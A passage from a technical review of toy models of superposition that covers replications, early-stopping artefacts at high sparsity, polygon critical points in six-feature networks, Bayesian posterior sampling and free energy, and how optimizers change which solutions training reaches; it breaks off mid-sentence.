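Only two of the replicators report redoing the phase diagrams. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the phase diagrams, the basic results, and the plot of dimensions per feature from the 400-feature sweep. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams, and also solved the two-feature loss exactly. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI obtained plots similar to those for the basic results, the clustering at fractions, and the jumps during training, "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, reproduced some of the basic graphs and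 found geometry consistent with the paper's in very small models.

Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, repeated the basic results and the hidden-ReLU experiments in which the network reconstructs its input, with identical findings. His write-up, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, also covers part of Anthropic's follow-up study, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. In that study, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2022 experiments all used unlimited data. This makes it safer to select runs by loss, because a run cannot get a low loss by memorising a fixed set of examples.

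The replications show that other people who follow the described procedure get the same pictures. We should expect this whether the pictures show the best solution or the path of gradient descent. Several groups that use gradient descent from similar starting weights should agree even if none of them reaches the optimum.

### Superposition that disappeared with more training

One later replication found a sweep that gave the wrong answer. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026), an independent researcher, repeated the phase diagram from scratch as groundwork for a study of interpretability tools. Bal used 20 hidden dimensions, 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, and seven sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with three seeds for each combination.

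The networks with 20 features serve as a control because their optimum is known. They have as many dimensions as features, so each feature can have its own dimension, and any W with perpendicular columns of length 1 reconstructs the input perfectly. No network should end up with superposition at any sparsity. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at S = 0.95, and about 82% at S = 0.99.

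Bal trained the suspect networks again for 8,000 steps. In all three seeds, every feature then had its own dimension, and the loss was close to zero. The earlier superposition was left over from the random starting weights.

Bal's explanation is that a rare feature seldom produces a gradient. The weights for a feature can learn to reconstruct it only from inputs in which it is active, and at S = 0.99 that is one input in a hundred. The same number of training steps therefore includes a fifth as many useful examples as at S = 0.95.

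Negative overlaps probably make this worse. If two columns point partly in opposite directions, the ReLU removes the interference when only one of the two features is active. Only inputs with both features active give the network a signal to separate them. These make up one input in 400 at S = 0.95 and one in 10,000 at S = 0.99, so the signal is 25 times weaker at S = 0.99.

The error is hard to notice because it looks like the expected result. The theory predicts superposition when data are sparse, which is also when short training leaves the most accidental overlap. In a network with more features than dimensions, the extra overlap would not seem surprising. Running more seeds or keeping the best run would not reveal the problem, since every run would stop too early. The sparsest part of the original two-feature diagram has an activation density of 0.01, the same as Bal's worst case, so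 the check matters there too.

Bal's results for the larger networks need more caution, because the printed formula for feature dimensionality differs from the one Elhage and colleagues use. It is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

without rescaling Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator, and so equals the original measure divided by ‖Wᵢ‖². The two agree for columns of length 1, which is why the converged control is safe, though the exact figures of 8% and 82% might shift. For short columns they disagree badly. Bal reports that 100% of features are dedicated when 160 dense features share 20 dimensions, but 20 dimensions cannot give more than 20 features a dimension each.

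The formula also explains a supposed new regime. With 160 features at S = 0.99, Bal finds a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature. The network still represents them all, because the squared column lengths average 1.40, although such a low dimensionality would normally suggest that it had dropped them. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a separate phase. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives the original measure, about 0.11, which is close to the 0.125 each feature would get if 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally. This looks like the full representation that Guo and colleagues describe, and their formula for the critical width gives about 7 dimensions here, well below 20.

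### What a sweep would have to report

A sweep could help decide between the two readings if it included the final loss of every seed at every point. If the optimum reading is right, the losses at a point should form one tight group. Several distinct groups would mean that runs end at different minima or get stuck on plateaus. A reader could then check whether the diagram's colour at that point represents the group with the lowest loss or the most common one.

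The share of runs in the lowest-loss group matters as much as the group's loss. If that share falls from 95% to 20% as the settings approach a border, the border in a diagram of the best runs would still be close to the optimum's, but the border in a diagram of typical runs would be somewhere else. The number of seeds also limits what one can conclude. If none of ten runs finds a better solution, there could still be one that up to about 26% of runs would reach, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 runs, that limit falls to 0.3%. More runs would not reveal a solution that gradient descent never reaches.

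*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the results of all eight training runs of a language model, which differed only in starting weights and data order. Five converged to a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and three failed, with 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separates good runs from bad by perplexity alone, before measuring how interpretable they are, so the selection cannot favour runs with the hoped-for structure.

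Sweeps also need convergence checks that cover the sparsest settings. The simplest check is to train for several times as long and see whether the loss or the arrangement changes. A control with a known optimum, such as Bal's networks with equal numbers of features and dimensions, is better because a loss curve can look flat while rare features are still moving.

Guo and colleagues come closest to this standard among the toy-model sweeps. Their loss levelled off before step 20,000 of 30,000, and in the main experiment each batch of 10,000 inputs contained about 50 active examples of every feature. When they repeated runs with ten seeds, the variation in the fraction of features represented rose only mildly below the transition, and the relative variation in the loss did not peak near it. They used a single seed for most other settings, which is reasonable when the spread is that small. But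 these measurements are averages over 10,000 features, whereas in the small networks of the original phase diagrams, a single feature on the wrong side of zero can change the colour of a point.

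## Records of training runs

A sweep records where each run ends. By tracking the weights during a run, researchers can also see which arrangements the network passes through, how long it stays in each, and what would have to change for it to reach a better one.

### Jumps between fractions

Elhage and colleagues looked at training only briefly, calling it a detour from their main subject. Using the setup of their 400-feature sweep, they picked one model whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs and plotted each feature's dimensionality throughout training. Some features jumped from one dimensionality to another, and some swapped places, instead of drifting smoothly towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

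A network that already uses nearly all its dimensions should show swaps, because the features' dimensionalities cannot add up to more than m. One feature can gain a large share only if others lose theirs.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth-looking loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these. If so, a flat stretch of the curve is weak evidence that training has finished. A run stopped between the two jumps would have had a steady loss but different fractions from the final ones. But we can't tell from a single run, chosen because its final result was tidy, whether antipodal pairs were the best solution or how often other runs reached them.

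### Several routes to an octahedron

The other example has six features in three dimensions, so the columns of W can be drawn as six arrows in space. The features come in two sets of three. All features in a set are active on the same inputs, but their values are independent. The two sets are also independent of each other.

Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple geometric change. The network first learned roughly what a linear model would learn, then moved to a better solution that used the ReLU. In the final arrangement, the feature vectors pointed to the corners of an octahedron, and each pair of opposite corners held one feature from each set.

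A short calculation, not in the paper, suggests why the linear stage comes first. For sparse data, the sum of the three features in a set, scaled to unit length, has a variance of about 5p/6. Any difference between them, scaled the same way, has a variance of only p/12. Small weights grow at a rate proportional to this variance, so a network learns the sum about ten times as fast as the differences. The three arrows of a set therefore start close together and have to separate later.

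In the middle of training, some runs went straight into an antiprism, a solid with two parallel triangles turned relative to each other, while others formed antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which geometry the arrows are closest to when the earlier stage ends. They describe the octahedron as "a strong attractor", so the different routes seem to end there.

The octahedron is also a very good solution. Two features from the same set are active together with probability p, and two from different sets with probability p². With columns of length 1 and no bias, the octahedron's three pairs across the sets have a total loss of p². If each set instead contained one pair and the two leftover features formed the third, the loss would be 2p/3 + p²/3. At p = 0.1, that is 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the octahedron. The octahedron also puts the three features of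 each set at right angles to each other, so features that are always active together don't interfere.

Among the recorded runs, these best support the view that the results describe the best solution. The runs take different paths but end in an arrangement that has a low loss for a clear reason. The path may still determine which feature is paired with which, since the sets can be matched in six equally good ways. Elhage and colleagues do not report how many runs they made or how many failed to reach the octahedron.

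### The loss when only one feature is active

Chen and colleagues studied a case where training regularly ends at a worse solution than the best one known. Their model has two hidden dimensions, and each input has exactly one active feature, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1. This is the limit of very sparse data when inputs with no active features are excluded. All features are equally important and frequent.

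With only one active feature, the expected loss splits into separate integrals that one can work out exactly. Suppose only feature j is active, with value x. The output for another feature i is

ReLU((Wᵢ · Wⱼ)x + bᵢ)

and should be zero. Write u for the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ. If the bias is zero or negative and u is no larger than −bᵢ, the output is zero for every x and there is no error. If u is larger, the interference gets through for large x, and the mean squared error is

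(u + bᵢ)³ / (3u)

The output for the active feature is ReLU(‖Wⱼ‖²x + bⱼ). A bias low enough to block the neighbours also lowers this output, so the column Wⱼ has to be longer to compensate.

### Which polygons are critical points

Chen and colleagues looked for critical points by describing the weights in terms of the lengths of the arrows, the angles between neighbouring arrows, and the biases. In a regular polygon, the loss has the same derivative with respect to every angle. The angles must add up to 360°, so widening one means narrowing another, and the effects on the loss cancel to first order. That leaves two equations, one for the common length and one for the common bias, which they solved numerically.

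They found solutions for polygons with five to eight corners and checked that the curvature there is positive in every direction except rotation of the whole polygon. Each of these polygons is therefore a local minimum when it includes every feature. Apart from multiples of four, they found no regular polygon that includes every feature and meets their conditions in any case they checked from nine to 203 features. Squares need separate treatment because the loss has no well-defined curvature there.

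A polygon remains a critical point when the network leaves out additional features. The table gives the losses when the network outputs zero for those features. The losses in the eight-feature column come from the general formula.

| Polygon | Column length | Bias | Loss, six features | Loss, eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0.1111 | 0.1667 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.0687 | 0.1349 |
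| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.0482 | 0.1195 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | – | 0.1145 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | – | 0.1155 |

With eight features, the heptagon has a slightly lower loss than the octagon. An eighth corner would crowd the others so much that it is better to leave one feature out. So the best solution is not always the polygon with the most corners.

With six features, the hexagon has the lowest loss of the critical points Chen and colleagues catalogued. The pentagon leaves out one feature, which contributes 0.0556, most of the pentagon's loss. The hexagon includes all six, but they are closer together, so each contributes about three times as much loss as a feature included in the pentagon.

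The network can leave out a feature in two ways. A *silent* feature has a negative bias and a short column, so its output is always zero. An *averaged* feature has a column of length zero and a bias of 1/12, so its output is always the feature's average value. With six features, a silent feature adds 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss, and an averaged one adds 0.0486. Replacing the pentagon's silent feature with an averaged one therefore lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180.

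Squares have more variants because features at the corners can also be silent if their biases are negative enough. Counting all combinations, Chen and colleagues list 18 families of critical points for six features, but do not claim the list is complete.

### Why a pentagon can hold a run

The hexagon's loss is about 30% lower than that of a pentagon with a silent sixth feature, but the gradient near such a pentagon does not indicate how to reach the hexagon.

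When the silent feature is active, its own output is zero because its column is too short to overcome its negative bias, and the other five outputs are zero because their biases block the small overlaps. The silent feature's output is also zero when another feature is active. Small changes to its column or bias leave all these outputs at zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, near the pentagon, the loss equals that of a five-feature network plus a constant, so it does not depend on the silent feature's weights.

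The gradient for those weights is zero on every input, so random batches cannot move them either. Random batches can only perturb the other five columns, which may eventually bring some output above zero if the silent feature is already close to that point.

The flat region is fairly large. If the sixth bias is −0.3 or lower, the sixth column can have a length of up to 0.24 in any direction without producing an output. (Chen and colleagues give a looser limit of about 0.53, but a column of that length pointing towards a corner would overcome that corner's bias of −0.28.)

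A run gets stuck for a different reason at the pentagon with an averaged sixth feature. The averaged feature's output is positive on every input, so it does receive gradients. If its column grows from zero to a small length t, the network starts to reconstruct the feature, which lowers the loss by 1.75t²/18. But because the output is positive, the ReLU removes neither positive nor negative interference, and the overlaps with the five corners raise the loss by 3.42t²/18. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the column back to zero. This agrees with a more general calculation by Chen and colleagues, who found positive curvature at this pentagon in every direction except rotation.

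To get from either pentagon to the hexagon, the network would have to make several changes together. The existing arrows must move from 72° apart to 60° apart and grow in length from 1.17 to 1.32. All five biases must fall from −0.28 to −0.62, and the sixth feature needs an arrow as long as the others. Making only some of these changes can raise the loss, which drops below the pentagon's only once most of them are in place.

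The two-feature model without a bias also has a ridge between its two minima. But this network has a bias and its data are as sparse as possible, so the problem can't come from a missing bias or dense data.

### The gradient-descent experiments

Chen and colleagues then trained six-feature networks with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. They used a fixed training set of 1,000 inputs, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Each run lasted 4,500 epochs (passes through the training set), or 225,000 steps. The starting weights formed a square, with random noise added at a standard deviation of 0.01.

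A second experiment consisted of 400 runs of 5,000 epochs each, with a training set of the same size. Each run started from weights sampled from the Bayesian posterior for 100 data points, which is the probability distribution over weights given that much data.

In both experiments, the loss plateaued at the levels of the known critical points and dropped suddenly between plateaus. Chen and colleagues report four sequences of transitions, which the table shows as numbers of features instead of in their notation. The losses follow from the costs given above.

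| Features represented | Averaged | Silent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 |
| 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 3 → 4 → 5 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 → 1 → 0 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 |

(The paper prints the start of the first sequence in two versions, with either two or three silent corners. Only the version with three, used here, gives a falling loss.)

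The fourth sequence goes from squares to a pentagon with a silent sixth feature, and then to a pentagon with an averaged sixth feature. None of the sequences reaches the hexagon. Chen and colleagues say they never observed a transition from pentagon to hexagon, but suggest it may occur with a low probability per step.

In every transition except the last one in the fourth sequence, one averaged feature gets an arrow and the number of silent features stays the same. The paper does not mention this pattern, which appears when the features of each type are counted. Averaged features can change because their outputs are positive and they keep receiving gradients, while silent features mostly stay silent.

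A run therefore does not visit every critical point in order of loss. For example, the loss in the third sequence drops from 0.208 to 0.160, skipping a critical point at 0.167 where three features have arrows and three are silent. To stop there, the run would have had to lose its remaining averaged features and silence one of them.

The one exception, in which the pentagon's silent feature becomes averaged, presumably starts near the edge of the flat region. If the silent feature's bias is just below zero, a slightly longer column can make its output positive when the feature is strongly active. The gradient then raises the bias, because the output is still far too low. None of the individually plotted runs shows this transition.

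### What the starting points decide

An appendix to the paper plots the seven runs, from a batch of 30 seeds, that had a transition. Three end at the pentagon with a loss of 0.069, and two end at a square with four represented features and a loss of 0.111. The other two end with losses of 0.167 and 0.222, the latter more than four times the loss of the hexagon. In all seven, the number of silent features on the first plateau equals the number at the end, so one could have predicted from that plateau how many features the run would represent.

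The plateaus match a list of critical points that Chen and colleagues derived from the loss function alone. One could predict from the loss surface that a run would stop near one of these points, but not that it would stop at 0.069 instead of 0.048, because that depends on where the run starts and the path it takes. This is direct evidence for the selection reading, and it comes from the standard form of the model, with a bias and tied weights.

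The experiment's starting points are useful for studying transitions but a poor basis for estimating how often ordinary training misses the hexagon. Chen and colleagues chose the perturbed squares so that runs would soon pass through high-loss critical points, which makes transitions easier to observe. Starting points sampled from a posterior based on only 100 data points also tend to be simple solutions with a high loss.

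If none of the 30 runs from the first kind of start reaches the hexagon, its true frequency for that start could still be as high as about 10%, at the 95% confidence level. For the 400 runs from posterior samples, Chen and colleagues plot the losses but do not report how many runs ended on each plateau. They give no success rate for networks that start from ordinary small random weights.

There is some reason to expect ordinary starts to do better. If all weights and biases start near zero, the columns are too short to produce much output, and the biases first move towards 1/12, the average value of a feature. The network then has six averaged features and no silent ones, whereas every sequence in the table starts with at least one silent feature. Features could still become silent later, if the growing columns interfere with them and push their biases below zero. Runs could also get stuck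 at the pentagon with an averaged sixth feature, which can trap them without any silent feature. This argument doesn't establish how often ordinary runs get stuck, but it shows why one shouldn't apply the results from perturbed squares to ordinary training.

The fixed training set is a smaller concern. Each of the six features is active in about 167 of the 1,000 examples, but not equally often. That slightly changes the losses of the polygons, but probably not enough to reverse a difference of 30%. Chen and colleagues also calculated the exact expected loss along each run, so the sample alone does not explain the plateaus.

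Elhage and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss for some small models. That practice would hide how often runs fail to reach the hexagon.

### Gradient flow in related models

A mathematical analysis of gradient flow could predict which starting weights lead to which polygon, replacing these observations. Several recent papers analyse training in similar models, but they change the part of the problem that matters here.

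The closest in appearance is *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), which studies a network of the form

y = ReLU(WᵀBWx + b)

W compresses N sparse features into K dimensions, as in the toy model, but it is random and fixed, and training adjusts only B and b. The analysis can therefore describe how fast a network learns despite interference, but not whether training would arrange the feature directions, which are the columns of W, into a pentagon or a hexagon.

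*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) examines how gradient flow leaves the saddle at the origin, where all weights are zero. Near the origin, scaling all the weights of an L-layer network by a constant scales the relevant part of the loss by the L-th power of that constant. The size and direction of the weights can then be studied separately, even though the ReLU makes the loss non-differentiable there. The paper finds a bias towards low-rank weights in the first escape from the saddle, so the network starts by using few independent directions. This resembles the early stage of the octahedron runs, in which the arrows of a set share a direction, but the networks differ and the result covers only the first escape.

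The flat regions around silent features are a more specific obstacle. At an ordinary saddle, some direction has negative curvature, and gradient descent with a little noise eventually escapes. At a *non-strict saddle*, no direction has negative curvature and at least one has zero curvature, so curvature alone does not reveal a way down. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies such points in a network with one hidden ReLU layer that learns a linear function, a framework that includes some autoencoders. The paper follows the weights from a random start through three phases, in which they align, grow and then settle near a solution. It has to track the whole path to show that gradient descent avoids these saddles. A proof that the toy model reaches the hexagon, or fails to, would probably need the same kind of argument, because a list of critical points and their curvatures does not determine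 the basins.

*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* gives a more precise account of gradient flow for one autoencoder with a different kind of data. It reduces the flow to two coupled equations, one for each of two hidden directions in the data. When a certain coefficient in the loss is zero or positive, the flow is very unlikely to find either direction in any time that grows more slowly than the square root of the input dimension. When the coefficient is negative and further conditions hold, the flow can find them in a time that grows only logarithmically with the dimension. Training time can therefore determine the outcome even where no local minimum traps the run, so a plateau in a finite run does not by itself prove that the run is stuck in one. The evidence that the pentagon is a local minimum is stronger, because Chen and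 colleagues calculated the loss around it and found no downhill direction nearby.

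## Searching the same loss by other means

All the networks so far were trained by some form of gradient descent, so their agreement could come from the shape of the loss, the training method, or both. To test the "any optimizer" claim directly, one would explore the same loss in another way and compare the solutions. Chen and colleagues did this for six features in two dimensions by sampling weights from the Bayesian posterior.

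### Why a worse fit can be more probable

The posterior gives each setting w of the weights and biases a probability density proportional to

exp(−nL(w)) · φ(w)

Here n is the number of data points, L(w) is the average loss on them, and φ is the *prior*, the density before any data are seen. Chen and colleagues used a standard normal prior, which favours small weights and biases. When the prior is equal, a setting with a lower loss has a higher density. But the probability of drawing something close to a hexagon also depends on how many nearby settings fit almost as well.

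To compare two shapes, one adds up the density over the region around each and takes the negative logarithm. The result is the region's *free energy*. For large n, it is approximately the score from the first section plus a roughly constant term c:

F = nL + λ log n + c

where L is now the loss of the best point in the region. A lower F means a more probable region.

The number λ is the *local learning coefficient*. In simple cases it is half the number of independent directions in which moving away from the solution raises the loss. Along each of these directions, only settings within about 1/√n of the solution fit almost as well, so each direction shrinks the region by a factor of √n and adds ½ log n to the free energy. Directions that leave the loss unchanged add no such term. A solution with many such directions is called degenerate and has a low λ.

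For the polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. Six columns with two weights each and six biases make 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ = 8.5. The pentagon with a silent sixth feature has three more free directions, because small changes to that feature's column and bias have no effect. That leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. If the sixth feature is averaged instead, its column must be zero and its bias must be 1/12, so those three directions are not free and λ is again 8.5.

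The hexagon's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.0206 per data point, but its extra complexity adds a penalty of 1.5 log n. Chen and colleagues also include the prior in c, which is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The hexagon's value is higher because it has longer columns and larger biases. The table applies these values at three sample sizes.

| Data points | Free energy of pentagon | Free energy of hexagon | More probable of the two |
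|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.5 | 83.3 | Pentagon, by about 6 to 1 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | Hexagon, by about 1,700 to 1 |

The two are equal at n = 601. The hexagon's fit advantage grows in proportion to n, while its complexity penalty grows only with log n, so the hexagon must be favored once n is large enough.

### What the sampler found

Chen and colleagues sampled with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method that generates each new setting of the weights from the previous one. It treats the negative log posterior as a landscape, gives the current weights a random push, and lets them roll without friction until their path starts to double back. It then picks a point from the path at random, using a rule that makes the chain visit each region, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability. The method uses gradients to calculate how the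 path bends, but it doesn't descend the loss, and a strong enough push can carry the weights out of a valley.

For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. Each chain took 5,000 steps after a 500-step warm-up, and they kept every tenth step, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They classified each sample by the number of corners of the smallest convex polygon around its six columns and by the number of positive biases.

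The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 data points. Almost any sample can be classified as a polygon by its corners, so Chen and colleagues also grouped similar samples and inspected members of each group. Above 400 data points, the samples were close to known critical points. Below 400, many were far from any known critical point, and the classification became unreliable.

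The match with the prediction of 601 is impressive but probably a little lucky. The formula is an approximation for large n, and its constants are poorly understood. Without the prior's contribution, the predicted switch would be near 445. The prediction also uses the full squared error, although the likelihood printed in the paper uses half of it. A sampler that followed the printed likelihood should have switched near 1,300, so the sampling code presumably used the full squared error.

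Smaller versions of the experiment also gave the expected results. With four features, the square has zero loss and was the most common shape at every sample size. With five, the most common shape changed from a square to a pentagon as n increased. A square with an averaged fifth feature has lower loss than a square with a silent fifth feature, but it was never the most common shape.

The sampler therefore visited the same family of shapes that appear in trained networks, without minimising anything. This is good evidence that the polygons come from the loss and are not artefacts of gradient descent. It is weaker evidence about which polygon a method will select. With 500 data points, even a sampler that works perfectly returns more pentagons than hexagons, although the pentagon is not the loss optimum, because posterior probability depends on a region's volume as well as its fit.

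At 1,000 data points, the results are reversed. The sampler mostly returned hexagons, while the training runs of Chen and colleagues, with the same number of data points and the same loss, never reached one. This difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because the starting points also differed. The sampler's chains started at random, while the training runs started near squares or at samples from a posterior for only 100 data points.

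The sampler can also get stuck. At n = 4,000, most chains started in the region of the pentagon with an averaged sixth feature and rarely left it. Only one of them reached the hexagon, and the share of hexagons in the output depended mainly on how many chains had started there. According to the free-energy formula, the hexagon should have been more than 10²⁰ times as probable as that pentagon. But the density contains exp(−nL), so the same barrier in the loss is four times as high for the chain at n = 4,000 as at n = 1,000.

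The sample size n acts like an inverse temperature here. Simulated annealing, a search method that allows many uphill moves at first and gradually fewer, amounts to raising n slowly during sampling. The chains at n = 1,000 still moved between shapes and already favoured the hexagon, so annealing that spent a long time near that value would probably find the hexagon.

### Do jumps in training have a Bayesian counterpart?

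In this model, sampling from the posterior at larger sample sizes n and training for longer both lead from simple shapes with high loss to more complicated ones with low loss. To connect the two processes, Chen and colleagues propose the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which states that whenever training jumps from one critical point to another, there is a sample size at which the second overtakes the first in posterior probability. This is a stronger claim than that both processes involve the same critical points, which one would expect anyway.

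A jump in training lowers the loss, so if the constants are ignored, the second solution overtakes the first at some sample size exactly when it has the higher λ. The estimated λ rose in all the recorded jumps. With the constants included, Chen and colleagues found a Bayesian counterpart for six of the eight jumps. For example, the jump from four represented features and one averaged feature to a full pentagon corresponds to a switch at about 380 data points.

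The other two cases, both jumps from one represented feature to two, are inconclusive. Any counterparts would occur at very small sample sizes, where the formula is unreliable and small changes in λ or the constants can create or remove a crossing. Most of the squares also lack an exact λ, so Chen and colleagues estimated it by letting the weights wander near a solution and measuring how much the loss rose. For the most degenerate squares, their standard settings gave negative values of λ, which are impossible, though the ranking of the solutions still looked right.

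This supports the hypothesis only modestly, because any pair of critical points passes the test if the one with lower loss is also more complicated, and that seems true of most pairs in this model. A jump to a solution with lower loss and clearly lower λ would count against the hypothesis, but none appeared in these runs.

Even if the hypothesis is true, training need not follow the posterior. The last recorded jump is from the pentagon with a silent feature to the one with an averaged feature. According to the published values, the second pentagon becomes more probable than the first at about 1,600 data points, but by then the hexagon is already more probable than either. Under the hypothesis, the change of order between the pentagons still counts as the jump's counterpart, even though the posterior has moved to the hexagon, which training did not find.

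### Other optimizers on the toy model

A more obvious test is to train the toy model with several optimizers and see whether the results change. The only such comparison that seems to exist is a blog post by an independent researcher, Jain's *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*. Jain used six equally important features, two hidden dimensions and a single sparsity. (The post gives it as 0.057, which must be the activation density, since the features would otherwise be active 94% of the time.)

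The post compares plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, RMSProp and AdamW. Adam and RMSProp adapt the step size for each weight, and AdamW does the same while also shrinking all weights a little at every step. Plain gradient descent failed to learn some features and produced no superposition under any settings Jain tried. The other three produced superposition, as either a pentagon or a hexagon. The shape depended on both the seed and the optimizer, so the same seed could give a hexagon with one optimizer and not with another.

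The selection reading predicts that last observation, because the starting point and the loss are the same and only the basins differ. The observation also shows that training from ordinary random weights can reach the hexagon. But Jain does not report the number of runs or how often each optimizer produced each shape, so we cannot tell whether any optimizer finds hexagons more often than the others.

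The result for plain gradient descent may reflect slow training. In the two-feature calculation, small weights grow at a rate of about 4p/3 times their size. With p = 0.057 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight would take roughly 30,000 steps to grow tenfold. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate per step even if its gradients are tiny. With Adam, a weight could go from 0 to 1 in about 1,000 steps. Plain gradient descent can maintain superposition, since Chen and colleagues used it in their runs, which started near squares and sometimes went on to form pentagons.

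No published study appears to have redrawn the diagram of sparsity against importance with a different optimizer. No one seems to have tested the toy model with evolution strategies (which try random changes and favour those that lower the loss), second-order methods (which use curvature as well as slope) or newer optimizers such as Muon. Even the large sweep by Guo and colleagues, whose results fit the calculated minimum well, used only Adam with its default settings and a single learning-rate schedule.

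### The same start, two different minima

One can calculate whether the optimizer matters for two equally important features in one dimension without a bias. The calculation below does not come from a published source. It replaces Adam with *sign descent*, which is Adam without its running averages. At each step, sign descent moves every weight up or down by the same small amount, using the gradient only to choose the direction.

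Suppose a is positive, w is negative and smaller in size, and both are close to zero. Write ρ for the ratio |w|/a. Inputs with one active feature push w away from zero, and inputs with both active mostly push it towards the sign of a. The first effect is the stronger one when

(1 − p)·(2ρ/3) > p·(1/4 − ρ²/2)

Under sign descent, both weights then grow by equal amounts, ρ rises towards 1, and the run ends at the antipodal pair. If the inequality fails, w shrinks, crosses zero and ends with the same sign as a.

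At p = 0.5, the inequality holds when ρ is above 0.31. A run that starts at a = 0.05 and w = −0.025 has ρ = 0.5, so sign descent reaches the antipodal pair, with a loss of 0.081. Gradient flow from the same point ends at the confused solution, with a loss of 0.104. The endpoints differ because the larger weight grows faster under gradient flow, and its pull on the smaller one eventually dominates.

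With random starting directions, sign descent reaches the antipodal pair in about 31% of runs at p = 0.5 and 47% at p = 0.1, however small the starting weights are. Gradient flow reaches it less often as the starting weights get smaller. Neither method reaches it when the weights start with the same sign, so both miss the optimum at least half the time.

This result clearly shows two optimizers producing different diagrams of training outcomes from the same loss function. But it comes from the model without a bias, where the confused solution is a local minimum. Random batches and Adam's running averages could also change the percentages.

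### Evidence from other networks

In other kinds of network, there is now a good deal of evidence that the optimizer affects which solution training finds, not just how quickly it finds one. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should choose an optimizer partly for the kind of solution it favours.

The closest theoretical result is by Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). They study a network with one hidden ReLU layer that separates two classes of points. One class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary between them is bent. They prove that gradient flow aligns all neurons with the same axis and produces a straight boundary, while sign descent also aligns some neurons with the two diagonals and produces a bent one. The reason is similar to that in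 the two-weight calculation, since sign descent moves a coordinate with a weak gradient as far as one with a strong gradient. However, the loss in the proof keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no optimum that either method could miss.

Muon splits each weight matrix's gradient into independent directions and gives them all equal strength before taking a step. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with Adam and stochastic gradient descent on image models of 11 and 22 million parameters, and with Adam alone on language models of 124 and 354 million. With equal training budgets, the networks trained with Muon spread their internal activity over more directions and performed better on corrupted inputs. For a simplified one-layer problem, Ruan and colleagues prove that the difference in spread remains when the methods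 have reached the same training loss.

Treating all directions equally does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment in which each image of a handwritten digit also contains one bright pixel whose position reveals the answer. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. The paper's explanation is that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, while Muon learns strong and weak ones together.

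In the toy model, this could matter for the octahedron runs, where the network learned the sum of three features about ten times as fast as the differences between them. Muon should remove much of that gap in speed, so the arrows of a set would separate earlier. The run might then take a different path, though it wouldn't necessarily reach a different solution.

Such differences may not show up in the loss. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) finds that, in forecasting financial time series, different optimizers can produce different functions whose test errors are statistically indistinguishable. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent on a related feature-learning task at four learning rates, with three seeds per combination (24 runs in total). At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss nearly 50%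 lower, but the features it learned were of about the same quality. A comparison on the toy model would therefore need to record both the loss and the table of overlaps, WᵀW.

Switching between these optimizers would not remove one trap in the toy model. When five features form a pentagon and a sixth is silent, the gradient for the sixth feature's column and bias is exactly zero on every input. Adam has nothing to rescale, and Muon's equalised step is still zero for that column. The silent feature therefore stays where it is once any leftover momentum has faded. An evolution strategy could move it, because it tests random changes without a gradient, but only if the changes are large enough to carry the feature out of the flat region and doing so lowers the loss.

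## Experiments that change the training procedure

Researchers can alter the path of training by changing the optimizer or the starting weights, adding noise, or shrinking the weights slightly at every step. If the loss function stays the same and the trained networks still differ in structure, the difference comes from training. Some of these changes also affect the loss function, so we need to check for that in each experiment.

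### Steering neurons towards single features

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to only one feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried to get more monosemantic neurons, which are easier to interpret, by changing how they trained a network. In their main task, a fixed random matrix P compresses n = 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the features from those numbers:

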